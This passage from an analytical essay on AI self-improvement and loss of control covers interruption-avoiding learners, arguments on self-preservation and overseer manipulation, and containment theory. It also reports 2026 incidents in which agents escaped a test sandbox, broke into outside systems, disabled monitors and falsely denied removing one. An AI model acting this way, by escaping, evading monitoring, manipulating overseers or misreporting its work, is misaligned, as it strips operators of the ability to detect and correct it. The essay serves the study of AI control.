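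Evolution can do this because organisms copy themselves. A fatal mutation kills one bacterium while something like 10³⁰ others survive. The program in the story has no copies, so one fatal mistake ends it. A training loop does preserve successful versions, but the later steps in the story mostly don't raise the score.

Still, Byrnes's claim that only foresight is unusually dangerous is too strong. The influenza virus has neither a world model nor a self-model, yet the 1918 pandemic killed tens of millions of people. Viruses that spread more easily from person to person made more copies of themselves, so selection favoured them. A loop without a self-model could produce something comparably dangerous if its score rewarded spreading or taking resources in the real world. A score that counts zeros in one computer's memory doesn't reward either of these.

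### Predictions that come true because somebody makes them

Within weeks, Byrnes decided that self-unawareness was unnecessary. Byrnes's *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019) adds that a lack of self-awareness might make the world model worse, since it seems useful for a system to know how it came to believe something. The new proposal relied instead on a training procedure in which the developers would choose all the data and its order in advance. Each update would make the system better at predicting an answer already on record. A prediction can't change that answer, so training would not favour predictions that influence the world.

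Suppose a system announces every morning whether a troubled bank will fail that day. When it predicts failure, customers rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. When it predicts survival, the bank survives 90% of the time. A loop that rewards accuracy on live results will favour predicting failure, because that prediction is right more often. The system can learn this without modelling the fact that its announcements cause the failures. If it trained instead on old records, in which no predictions were announced and 90% of similar banks survived, it would learn to predict survival.

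Byrnes later became less confident in this argument and less enthusiastic about the approach. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), Byrnes wrote that the original proposal "wasn't a great post", but still saw no incentive for a system trained on fixed answers to represent the wider effects of its own calculations.

Giving a system no incentive to exploit its influence on the world doesn't guarantee that it won't. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) points out that training on historical data could produce any of several policies, which may behave differently on new questions. A system that ignores its influence and one that would exploit it could give the same answers throughout training, and so get the same score.

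### Learning to avoid being stopped

A robot can learn to avoid being stopped even if it has no concept of an off switch. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong describe a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside, which is more important and earns a larger reward. When it rains, a person stops the robot outside and brings it in. The robot may then learn to stay indoors all the time.

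Suppose sorting earns 6 points. Once outside, the robot can fetch a box for 10 points or go back in for nothing. It rains on half the days, and the operator then makes the robot go back in. The robot keeps an estimate, *Q*, of how much going out is worth, and updates it after every trip:

new *Q* = *Q* + 0.1 × (target − *Q*)

Sarsa is an *on-policy* method, which means it learns the value of what the robot actually does, including interruptions. Its target is 10 on dry days and 0 on wet days. If *Q* is 5, a dry day raises it to 5.5 and a wet day then lowers it to 4.95, so it stays around 5. Sorting is worth 6, so the robot learns to stay inside.

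Q-learning uses the value of the best action available outside, even if the operator stops the robot from taking it. Once the robot has learned that fetching a box is worth 10, the target is 10 on both wet and dry days, so *Q* rises towards 10 and the robot keeps going out.

Neither the Sarsa calculation nor the Q-learning one represents the robot, the operator or the possibility of switching the robot off. Sarsa still produces a robot that avoids interruption, so this part of premise 7 is correct. Designers can prevent this behaviour by using Q-learning's update rule instead. They don't have to remove a self-model, since neither robot has one.

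Orseau and Armstrong proved that, under certain conditions, Q-learning becomes indifferent to interruptions in the long run. For example, the agent must keep exploring, and its operators must not interrupt it so much that it never learns what each action is worth. Orseau and Armstrong also showed that a simple change gives Sarsa the same property.

Because it is indifferent to interruption, the Q-learning robot earns 5 points a day on average, although it could earn 6 by staying inside. This indifference also depends on how the robot records an interruption. If the operator switches it off after it starts to fetch a box but before the points arrive, and the robot records that fetching earned 0, Q-learning will also estimate that fetching is worth only 5 points on average.

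A similar effect could arise in language models, which developers often train with on-policy methods. If reviewers stop certain kinds of work during training and the unfinished work scores badly, the model will learn to do less of those kinds of work. This could be harmless, for instance if the work was going wrong, but it could also teach the model to choose methods that reviewers are less likely to notice.

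Learning of this kind is slow and needs repeated interruptions. If the Sarsa robot starts with an estimate of 10, the estimate typically takes about 16 trips, eight of them in the rain, to fall below 6. The robot learns nothing from a permanent shutdown, because it makes no further updates. It also has no defence against a new kind of switch. A planner with a self-model could work out that the new switch would stop it and act before anybody used it, which would be a large advantage against operators who can change their methods.

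*Building selfless agents to avoid instrumental self-preservation* (2023) proposes a way to remove this advantage. It describes an agent, built on a language model, that can't understand that its computation exists somewhere in the physical world. Because language models are probabilistic, the proposed method is meant to approach this result over time. If it worked, the agent could not plan to prevent its own shutdown. But it could still learn to avoid interruptions as the Sarsa robot does, without understanding where its computation is.

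### An agent that leaves itself out of the world

An agent without a self-model can also fail to protect its own hardware. Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the work on BoMAI described earlier, devised an idealised agent called AIXI. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, giving more weight to shorter programs, and then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can build AIXI because it would need unlimited computing power, but researchers use it to study what very intelligent agents might do.

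AIXI is defined mathematically as sending actions to the world and receiving observations, while its own calculations happen outside the world. None of the programs it considers can contain AIXI, because no ordinary program can carry out its calculations. AIXI can consider the possibility that its camera goes dark and its rewards stop, but it can't represent the destruction of the process that chooses its actions. Researchers call this the anvil problem, because a robot based on AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer while exploring.

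Suppose AIXI earns 10 points for pressing the correct one of two buttons. It can raise the prize to 12 points by running its processor dangerously fast, but the damaged processor will then press a button at random. The wrong button earns nothing, so the average result is 6 points. AIXI expects 12 because it assumes it will always choose the best action. Repeated minor damage might teach it some caution, if its commands seemed to have no effect. But it can't learn this from damage that destroys it the first time, such as being crushed by an anvil.

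Whether AIXI avoids death can also depend on an arbitrary choice of where zero falls on its reward scale. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) treats death as the end of AIXI's observations, which is equivalent to receiving zero reward forever. If AIXI expects to earn 0.5 points at every step, it prefers to stay alive, but if its designers subtract 1 from every reward, it expects to lose 0.5 points at every step and prefers to die. For an agent that could not die, the same subtraction would not change which plan was best.

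An agent that can predict itself faces a logical problem. If a program receives a prediction of its own output, 0 or 1, and then prints the other number, any definite prediction will be wrong. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this problem by having the program query an oracle about whether the program is more likely to print 1 than 0, and allowing the oracle to answer at random when the chances are exactly equal. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, so the oracle's answers are consistent with the program's output.

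Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) used such oracles to define agents that can reason about worlds containing other agents as powerful as themselves. In later theoretical work, agents predict their own future actions as well as what they will observe. These agents are still idealisations, but a practical system doesn't need a perfect self-model. People, for example, make wills and avoid driving when tired, although they know very little about how their brains work.

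A loop may therefore produce a capable system that is bad at protecting itself. Operators can't count on this to last, because a loop that tests its candidates in environments that can damage them will favour any self-model that helps them avoid damage.

### Whether lasting self-improvement needs self-reference

Premise 3 would conflict with premise 7 if a system had to understand itself to keep improving itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue for something close to this requirement. They start from von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain level of complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves. His design for a self-copying machine includes a tape that describes the machine. The machine uses the tape as instructions for building a new machine, then gives the new machine a copy of the tape.

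A computer program can do something similar. A quine, for example, prints its own source code by using a stored description of itself both as instructions and as text to print. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, is much more general. For any computable procedure *f* that turns one program into another, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does. Suppose *f* takes a program and produces a second program, which simulates the original for a limited time, scores the result and writes a modified version. By the theorem, some program then does all of this to itself.

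Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conjecture that a system needs this kind of structure to keep improving itself without human help, a requirement they call the introspection threshold. In support, they prove that a program needs a complete description of itself if it can change any part of its own code in any way it chooses and still keep this ability.

The proof makes two assumptions that exclude many real loops. The first is that the program gets no part of its own code from outside, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, described earlier, can read their code from a computer's storage. The second is that the program works out each change itself, which rules out the random changes that the five-line loop and natural selection depend on.

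Zhang, Yuan and Zhang say that random change leads to decline. That is often true of random change alone, but a loop also rejects changes that lower the score. Evolution produced human brains this way. Evolution also supports part of their case, since organisms carry a description of themselves in their DNA and pass on copies of it. But a bacterium doesn't have to simulate itself or predict the effects of a mutation. This suggests that lasting improvement needs a reliable way to copy what works, which a training loop can get from ordinary computer storage.

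The theorem also requires an agent to have much more control over itself than useful self-improvement does. In the Hyperagents experiments described earlier, agents improved the procedure they used to make improvements, although they could not change the weights of the language model they ran on. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang are right that such systems still depend on outside tests and on parts they can't alter. It is not yet known whether improvement can last without them.

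Another of their theorems is that a self-modifying program with the right structure can reach any possible source code through a series of changes. However, in the proof, the program tries possible texts in order until it reaches the right one, which could take as long as the blind guessing described at the start. They also prove that no procedure can decide in every case whether a change to a program is an improvement. A loop can still test each change for a limited time, as real loops do, but some changes that pass will later turn out to be harmful.

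A program that can rewrite all of its own code can also rewrite any safety rule stored there. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that permanent rules must be enforced by something outside the program that it can't alter, whether hardware, separate software or people. The five-line loop protects its target this way, because `score` is outside `current`.

A complete description of a program's own code is also different from a self-model in the sense of premise 7. A quine contains everything needed to reproduce its source code, but it has no model of the world or of the computer it runs on, so it could not work out that unplugging the computer would stop it. An agent could also know that operators can switch it off without being able to read its own code. So even if lasting self-improvement requires self-reference, it might not require the kind of self-model that would help a system resist its operators.

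### An AI that declines to build its successor

A self-model might even discourage self-improvement. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that an AI capable of improving itself would usually have good reason not to, because a more capable successor might have different goals. People worry about building powerful AI for the same reason. Salib uses words such as "fear" and "want" as metaphors for how a goal-seeking AI would act, and doesn't claim it would have feelings.

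In Salib's example, an AI trains on making paperclips by bending metal and comes to value bending for its own sake. It trains a better successor with the same scoring rule. The successor discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is faster, and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips and scores higher, but the original AI sees it as a failure that uses up metal the original wanted to bend. Copying the scoring rule is therefore not enough to pass on the original AI's goals. It would have to find those learned goals among billions of numbers and transfer them, which people don't know how to do either.

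Salib considers the order in which an AI might gain three abilities: recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, improving itself, and making sure that a successor shares its goals. Recognising the danger looks easiest, since most people can understand it from a film and GPT-4 could already explain it. Improving AI takes expert knowledge, and nobody has solved the problem of giving an AI the right goals. If AIs gain the abilities in that order, those that reach roughly human level will prefer to stop improving themselves until they have solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts a plateau at about that level, at least if the AIs have any say.

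There has been no sign of such a plateau so far. Claude does a growing share of the work on Anthropic's next models. But this isn't a clear test of the prediction, because people decide to build each successor and Claude works under their instructions. It does show that a model able to explain a danger can still help create it.

Whether an AI should risk building a successor also depends on what happens if it doesn't. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of achieving its goal by itself. A successor that shared the goal would certainly achieve it, and one that didn't would certainly prevent it. If there is a 50% chance that the successor would share the goal, the AI does better not to build it. But if its operators are about to replace it, the AI's own chance of success may be only 1%. It then does better to build a successor even if there is only a 5% chance that the successor would share its goal.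 Companies replace their models often, so an AI that cares about what happens after its replacement could often be in this situation.

Salib also considers two ways an AI could become more powerful without training a successor, which are running on faster computers and making copies of itself. He accepts that faster hardware carries relatively little risk for the AI, but argues that getting it might mean building a chip factory, which people would probably notice. An AI running much faster might also develop new priorities. Copies could become rivals if each one wanted to do the task itself, and large groups often behave in ways their members don't intend.

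These objections are weaker than Salib's case against retraining. An AI with money and access can rent faster computers without building a factory. Exact copies of an AI are rivals only if each copy's goals refer to itself. Salib expects such goals to be common because training rewards an AI for what it does itself. But training can also reward a result, such as a program that passes its tests, regardless of which copy produces it. An AI that refused to retrain itself because its goals might change could therefore still have reason to seek more computers. This would weaken premise 3 but leave premise 4 intact.

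Salib's argument doesn't apply to a simple learning loop, which has no goals of its own to protect. He excludes systems that lack even a basic model of their own goals, and calls it a serious danger that people might use such systems to improve AI. A loop without a self-model will keep any successor that scores better, however different the successor's goals are.

Salib also suggests that AIs might stop people from building better ones, for example by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. He sees this as a possible protection against superintelligence. But operators whose AI secretly sabotages their research have already lost some control over it, even if it never improves itself.

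## Whether operators who are outcompeted lose control

The best chess engines have beaten every human player for about twenty years, but a small child can still stop one by unplugging it. The engine is better at chess, but it takes nothing its operators need and can't prevent anyone from unplugging it. Operators can also lose a contest for resources and keep control. The firm described earlier, for example, can still switch off the program that outcompetes its traders.

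A machine could become uncontrollable if it could defeat the particular measures its operators used against it, even if it weren't superhuman in general. In 1935 Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. Australia now has about 200 million of them, and nobody knows how to remove them. The toads are beyond control because they breed faster than people can catch them, although people are better than toads at almost any task.

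Some philosophers think that greater intelligence alone puts a machine beyond control. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, takes a superintelligence to be more intelligent than every human, and assumes that anyone who limits what it can do must be at least as intelligent as it is. A human who limited one would then be more intelligent than every human, including themselves, which is a contradiction.

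The argument depends on the added premise, and Rudnick accepts that nothing like it holds for minds in general. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, which has no brain, invades an ant's muscles and makes the ant climb a plant and bite down on a leaf. The fungus then grows out of the ant's body and infects more ants. Rudnick therefore restricts the premise to superintelligences, so that ants no longer count against it. But the restriction gives no reason to believe the premise. A machine in a locked room could stop a guard from unplugging it only by doing something, such as persuading the guard or hiding from the guard any need to unplug it, and the definition of intelligence doesn't settle whether it could.

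### When owning the power supply stops helping

Operators who own the electricity, the computers and the only copy of a system can stop it at any moment, however clever it is. They have less control if they don't know that anything is wrong, or if a copy is running on somebody else's computers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. The copy would still need expensive hardware, and the owner of that hardware could switch it off too, but only after discovering it. Rudnick cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's related point that nobody could punish an AI for breaking a promise if it had backed itself up in many places.

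Operators can also come to depend on a system so much that they can't practically switch it off, even if the switch still works and the system didn't plan this. Suppose a company's AI handles its orders and payroll, and wastes $10 million a year by choosing poor suppliers. In the first year, the staff who used to do this work could take over again within a week, and switching the AI off would cost $1 million. Five years later those people have left, and switching it off would cost $200 million while the company rebuilt the department. It would take 20 years of avoided waste to recover that cost.

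Operators who are outcompeted therefore lose control mainly when they lose the resources that control depends on. The trading firm could lose control of its program if the program replaced the engineers who knew how to run the business without it, or took over the budget of the staff who checked its work.

### A reason to avoid being switched off

A system that plans may have a reason to weaken its operators' control, whatever its goal. Suppose a machine will make 1,000 paperclips in a production run if nobody stops it, and it estimates a 20% chance that its operators will stop it halfway. Its expected output is then 900 paperclips, a tenth less than if it could not be stopped. The same risk would also reduce the expected output of a machine growing tomatoes by a tenth.

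In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that a veto, meaning people's standing power to stop or redirect an agent, lowers the agent's expected success at almost any goal. This holds only if the agent treats its goal as settled and expects to learn nothing from being overruled, either about the goal or about its own mistakes. The goal also must not depend on the survival and welfare of the people who hold the veto.

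The loss doesn't mean that the agent will resist. Suppose resisting would use up materials for 20 paperclips, and the operators would scrap the machine immediately if they caught it. Resisting is then worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below about 8%. Good monitoring doesn't change the machine's loss of 100 paperclips, but it makes resistance not worth attempting. Clark also distinguishes between a loss and an incentive to act. The veto gives the agent such an incentive only if some way of weakening it has a positive expected value.

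The philosopher Gallow doubts that an agent with randomly chosen desires would be more likely than not to promote its own survival. Clark replies that the argument for self-preservation doesn't depend on random desires, because stopping early makes any goal that takes time harder to achieve. But Clark concedes that the direction of an incentive, without its size, isn't enough to predict what an agent will do.

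Clark's main addition to the older literature concerns agents with kind goals. An agent that wants people to live well has a strong reason not to kill them, but it may still gain by making sure they never overrule it. Suppose an agent wants to maximise the total welfare of a million people, each of whom can have up to one point. A hundred of them hold a veto, and the agent expects their interventions to reduce the total by 1%, or 10,000 points. Even if manipulating all hundred into never using the veto ruined their lives completely, the loss would be only 100 points, so the agent would still choose to do it. Manipulation would stop increasing the expected total only if at least 10,000 people held the veto.

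The arithmetic depends on the assumptions that welfare adds up across people and that manipulation harms only the overseers. It also depends on Clark's stipulation, made without evidence, that the most the agent could achieve equals the population's total welfare. The most important assumption is that the agent sees no value in being corrected.

Without that assumption, the agent may want to keep the veto in place. For example, an agent might have a plan that is equally likely to do 10 points of good or 10 points of harm, and be unable to tell which. If nobody can stop it, its expected score is 0. An overseer who always stops the plan when it is harmful, and only then, raises the expected score to 5. One who judges wrongly one time in five raises it to 3, and one who is right only half the time leaves it at 0. So an agent that is unsure of its goal has reason to accept correction from competent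 people, although this reason weakens as the agent becomes more confident or trusts their judgement less.

Another option is to build agents with incomplete preferences, which for some pairs of outcomes neither prefer one nor rank both as equally good. Such an agent might have no preference between a short run and a long one. Clark's calculations require an agent that can put every outcome on a single scale, and Clark acknowledges that Thornley's leading proposal for agents that accept shutdown deliberately avoids such a scale.

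The five-line loop makes no such calculations, so the argument applies only to what a loop might produce. A loop can train a system to avoid interruptions without any planning, as it did with the warehouse robot described earlier, but only if the interruptions lower the system's score in training.

### Machines that need a different planet

The systems theorist Forrest Landry has proposed another route to losing control, which doesn't require machines to have goals. It concerns self-sufficient machinery that mines its own materials, makes its own chips and replaces its own worn-out parts. Supporters call the process substrate-needs convergence because it depends on what the machines are made of.

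The argument begins with the fact that hardware wears out, so only parts that get replaced remain in the population. Each part also has side effects on its surroundings, which differ between designs. If a part's side effects happen to make it easier to produce and maintain more of that part, it will become more common. In effect, the whole industrial system becomes a learning loop with persistence as its score, a score that no operator wrote.

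The remaining premises concern people, whose bodies have to stay near room temperature throughout their lives and need air, water and food. Factories make chips at very high temperatures, and finished hardware can work in cold, dry or poisonous places where people would die. Landry's supporters add that no control system could detect and correct every side effect of so much machinery. They conclude that the planet would drift towards conditions that suit the machines and kill humans, whatever goals the machines started with. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

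A critic replied that this describes a plausible future but doesn't prove that it must happen. The machines could use the rest of the solar system instead of the Earth. Evolution has also produced many partnerships between very different organisms. The critic compared the machines to the Hindu majority in India, who could treat cows as a source of meat but have refused for centuries to do so. (Another participant pointed out that the custom also has economic benefits, since families without land can let a cow graze on other people's.)

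A defender answered that a population of machines doesn't make decisions as a group. Even if most left for space, any that stayed would have the Earth's resources to themselves and would multiply. People are also of no use to machines that can do everything for themselves, so selection would not favour machines that kept people alive.

Whether operators lose control depends largely on whether they can remove harmful variants faster than selection spreads them. Suppose one part in a million has a harmful side effect and multiplies 5% a year faster than the others. After about 280 years, such parts will make up half the population. But if inspectors find and remove 6% of them every year, they will die out. Supporters of the argument expect inspection to fail eventually, because the variants that survive it will be the ones it can't detect. This is a real difficulty, and antibiotic resistance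 develops in a similar way, but it doesn't follow that an undetectable variant must always arise and be deadly to people.

Selection also needs differences that parts pass on to their replacements, and engineers can make these rare. A common check attaches a 256-bit code to each copied file, and only about one random copying error in 10⁷⁷ would go unnoticed. Such checks protect software that should stay the same, but not systems that keep learning, and hardware varies however carefully a factory makes it.

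The larger gap in Landry's argument is its starting point. Today's AI systems depend on people to mine materials, build factories and repair power lines. By the time machinery could do all this work without people, people would already have given up most of their means of control. The argument is therefore more about what might follow a loss of control than about how control would be lost. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, describes a version that could start while people still ran the factories. If AI systems could copy themselves, those best at getting computing power and money would spread fastest.

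### No single test for every program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue from the theory of computation in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that perfect containment is impossible. They build on the halting problem. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

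Any program that can't affect the outside world can be given a final instruction that harms people. The combined program does harm if the original program stops, and otherwise never reaches that instruction. So a test that could always tell whether a program is harmful could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For example, the original program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Whether the combined program is harmful then depends on whether such a number exists, a question mathematicians have discussed since 1742.

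Rice's theorem extends this to every property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, no test can determine for every program whether it will ever print the number 7. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length, which are easy to check.

These results rule out a test that works for all programs, but they don't rule out showing that a particular program is safe. For example, a program that adds two numbers, prints the answer and stops will never print anything else. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is very pessimistic about keeping powerful systems confined, also notes that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues covers only arbitrary programs.

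One of their examples has since shown that a particular case can be settled even when the general problem is unsolvable. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping, and no general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016 the best known program with five internal states wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 others of that size might still have beaten it. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that it was the busy beaver for that size.

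The theorem also sets a demanding standard for containment. Alfonseca and colleagues define a successful control strategy as one that blocks a machine whenever it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. Without the second requirement, a test can be perfectly safe. It could block every program, or it could approve only programs it can prove harmless. The less extreme test would still reject many useful programs, so its users would lose some of the benefits.

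Engineers already prove that software for railways and other dangerous work meets its specification. Alfonseca and colleagues object that such proofs work only for very restricted programs, while a superintelligence would run general-purpose code and take in information about the whole world. Their objection is a good reason to doubt that anyone could check all of its behaviour in advance, but it concerns practical difficulty, which the theorem doesn't settle.

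Operators can also build a system to halt instead of trying to predict whether it will. They can run any program inside another one that counts its steps and ends it after a billion. As long as the program can't alter the counter, it will always stop, and operators can prove this without understanding what it does. But it might still do serious damage or start a copy elsewhere within those billion steps.

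### Turning the behaviour up and down

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested how easily a short instruction could change what language models propose to do. The study used 76 written scenarios in which a model had a chance to, for example, avoid shutdown, copy itself, gain extra access or evade monitoring. Each prompt ended with one of two instructions. One encouraged the model to finish its task without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed. The other told it to be open, accept being overruled, and not deceive, copy itself or resist shutdown. Another AI model then judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed the unwanted behaviour.

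The study used two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, with about 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. "Base" models are trained only to predict text, "Instruct" models are also trained to follow instructions, and "Thinking" models are trained to reason at length.

| Model | Unwanted behaviour when encouraged | Unwanted behaviour when discouraged | Refusals when discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.9% | 23.5% | 0% |
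| 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% | 2.8% |
| 30B Base | 60.0% | 25.4% | 2.8% |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% | 19.7% |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% | 21.1% |

A few sentences were enough to lower the 30B Instruct model's rate from 81.7% to 2.8%. The larger models were no harder to restrain than the smaller ones, which counts against the idea that control must weaken as ability grows. But the difference between 4.2% and 2.8% is a single answer, and Hoscilowicz warns against drawing conclusions from gaps of a few points. Part of the improvement in the larger models came from refusing to do the task. Refusing is safe, but a company that needed the work done would have to give it to a person or another model.

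The models only described what they would do. They had no real systems to break into and no long task during which they might lose sight of the instruction. The study compared the two instructions with each other, so it doesn't show how the models would behave with neither. All six models in the table are far less capable than the best ones in use by the end of 2026.

A model that is easy to steer can also be steered towards unwanted behaviour. The 30B Instruct model behaved best when its instructions discouraged the unwanted behaviour, and tied for worst when they encouraged it. Anyone who downloads a model can give it instructions that encourage such behaviour, or retrain it. Hoscilowicz suggests that the main danger from very capable models of this kind might be that they do exactly what people misusing them want.

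### Agents that broke their limits in 2026

The best evidence about losing control of real systems comes from a series of accidents OpenAI had with its own agents in 2026. In the most serious, agents in a test of hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and onto the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mostly looking for ways to cheat on the test.

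The training loop probably contributed. During a training run that fed into the main model involved, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to do similar things in the test. This fits premise 4 better than the cryptocurrency mining did, because the agents sought a higher score by taking access they hadn't been given. Some even stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and information that might help the whole group.

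The agents kept attacking another company's computers for days without raising their scores. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. Most of the agents already had the right answer from cheating, but they believed the test would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version didn't do. A system can therefore cause harm in pursuit of resources without getting better at its task.

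OpenAI regained control after a first attempt failed. When the agents caused an outage in early July, its security team removed their access and rebuilt the affected system, which also wiped the message board. The team didn't yet understand how the agents had been working together. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had restored the message board and their internet connection. A security alert on 19 July led staff to investigate and begin stopping the test runs. The company later locked away the main model's weights and delayed its most advanced training. Scribner reports that researchers who studied the incident saw signs that the agents would resist shutdown or modification, but any resistance was unsuccessful.

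The operators' main problem was finding out in time. An internal team noticed some of the unauthorised communication in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, more than three weeks before OpenAI stopped the runs.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a separate case that ended more smoothly. Staff were using a model built for very long tasks when it began to fail in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, designed new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before giving staff limited access again.

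In Australia it took much longer for anybody to notice. On 19 June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, almost two months later, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It didn't tell the agency responsible for the portal until 10 September, and its email went unread for nearly 36 hours.

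OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted anything or kept any access, so in that sense there was no continuing loss of control to reverse. But nobody at the company knew about the agent's behaviour for almost two months, so nobody could have corrected it. Australia's prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

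OpenAI began publishing such cases regularly in September. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first batch, including an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". In October the company added four more, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical, and *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that months passed before the company discovered or disclosed them. Published incidents can't show how often agents misbehave, because they omit undiscovered incidents and the number of runs that went well.

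In two cases from October, AI agents disabled monitoring. On 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Somebody had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat, and it treated this as a reason to silence the alerts. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes the other case, which OpenAI discovered three days later. An agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's monitor so that the result would match an example it was copying, then told the user that it hadn't removed it.

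In both cases the agent considered whether to keep the safeguard, then took a routine instruction as permission to weaken it. The short instructions in Hoscilowicz's study worked because the models applied them as intended, which these agents didn't do. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI hasn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring, and is developing tests to find out.

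Either explanation would be a problem for operators who rely on being able to shut the agent down, because they need to know when to do it. An agent that removes a monitor by mistake leaves them as badly informed as one that removes it on purpose. Asking the agent wouldn't have helped in the second case, because its answer was false. A monitor that runs outside the agent's reach and raises an alarm when its signal stops would have alerted the operators in both cases.
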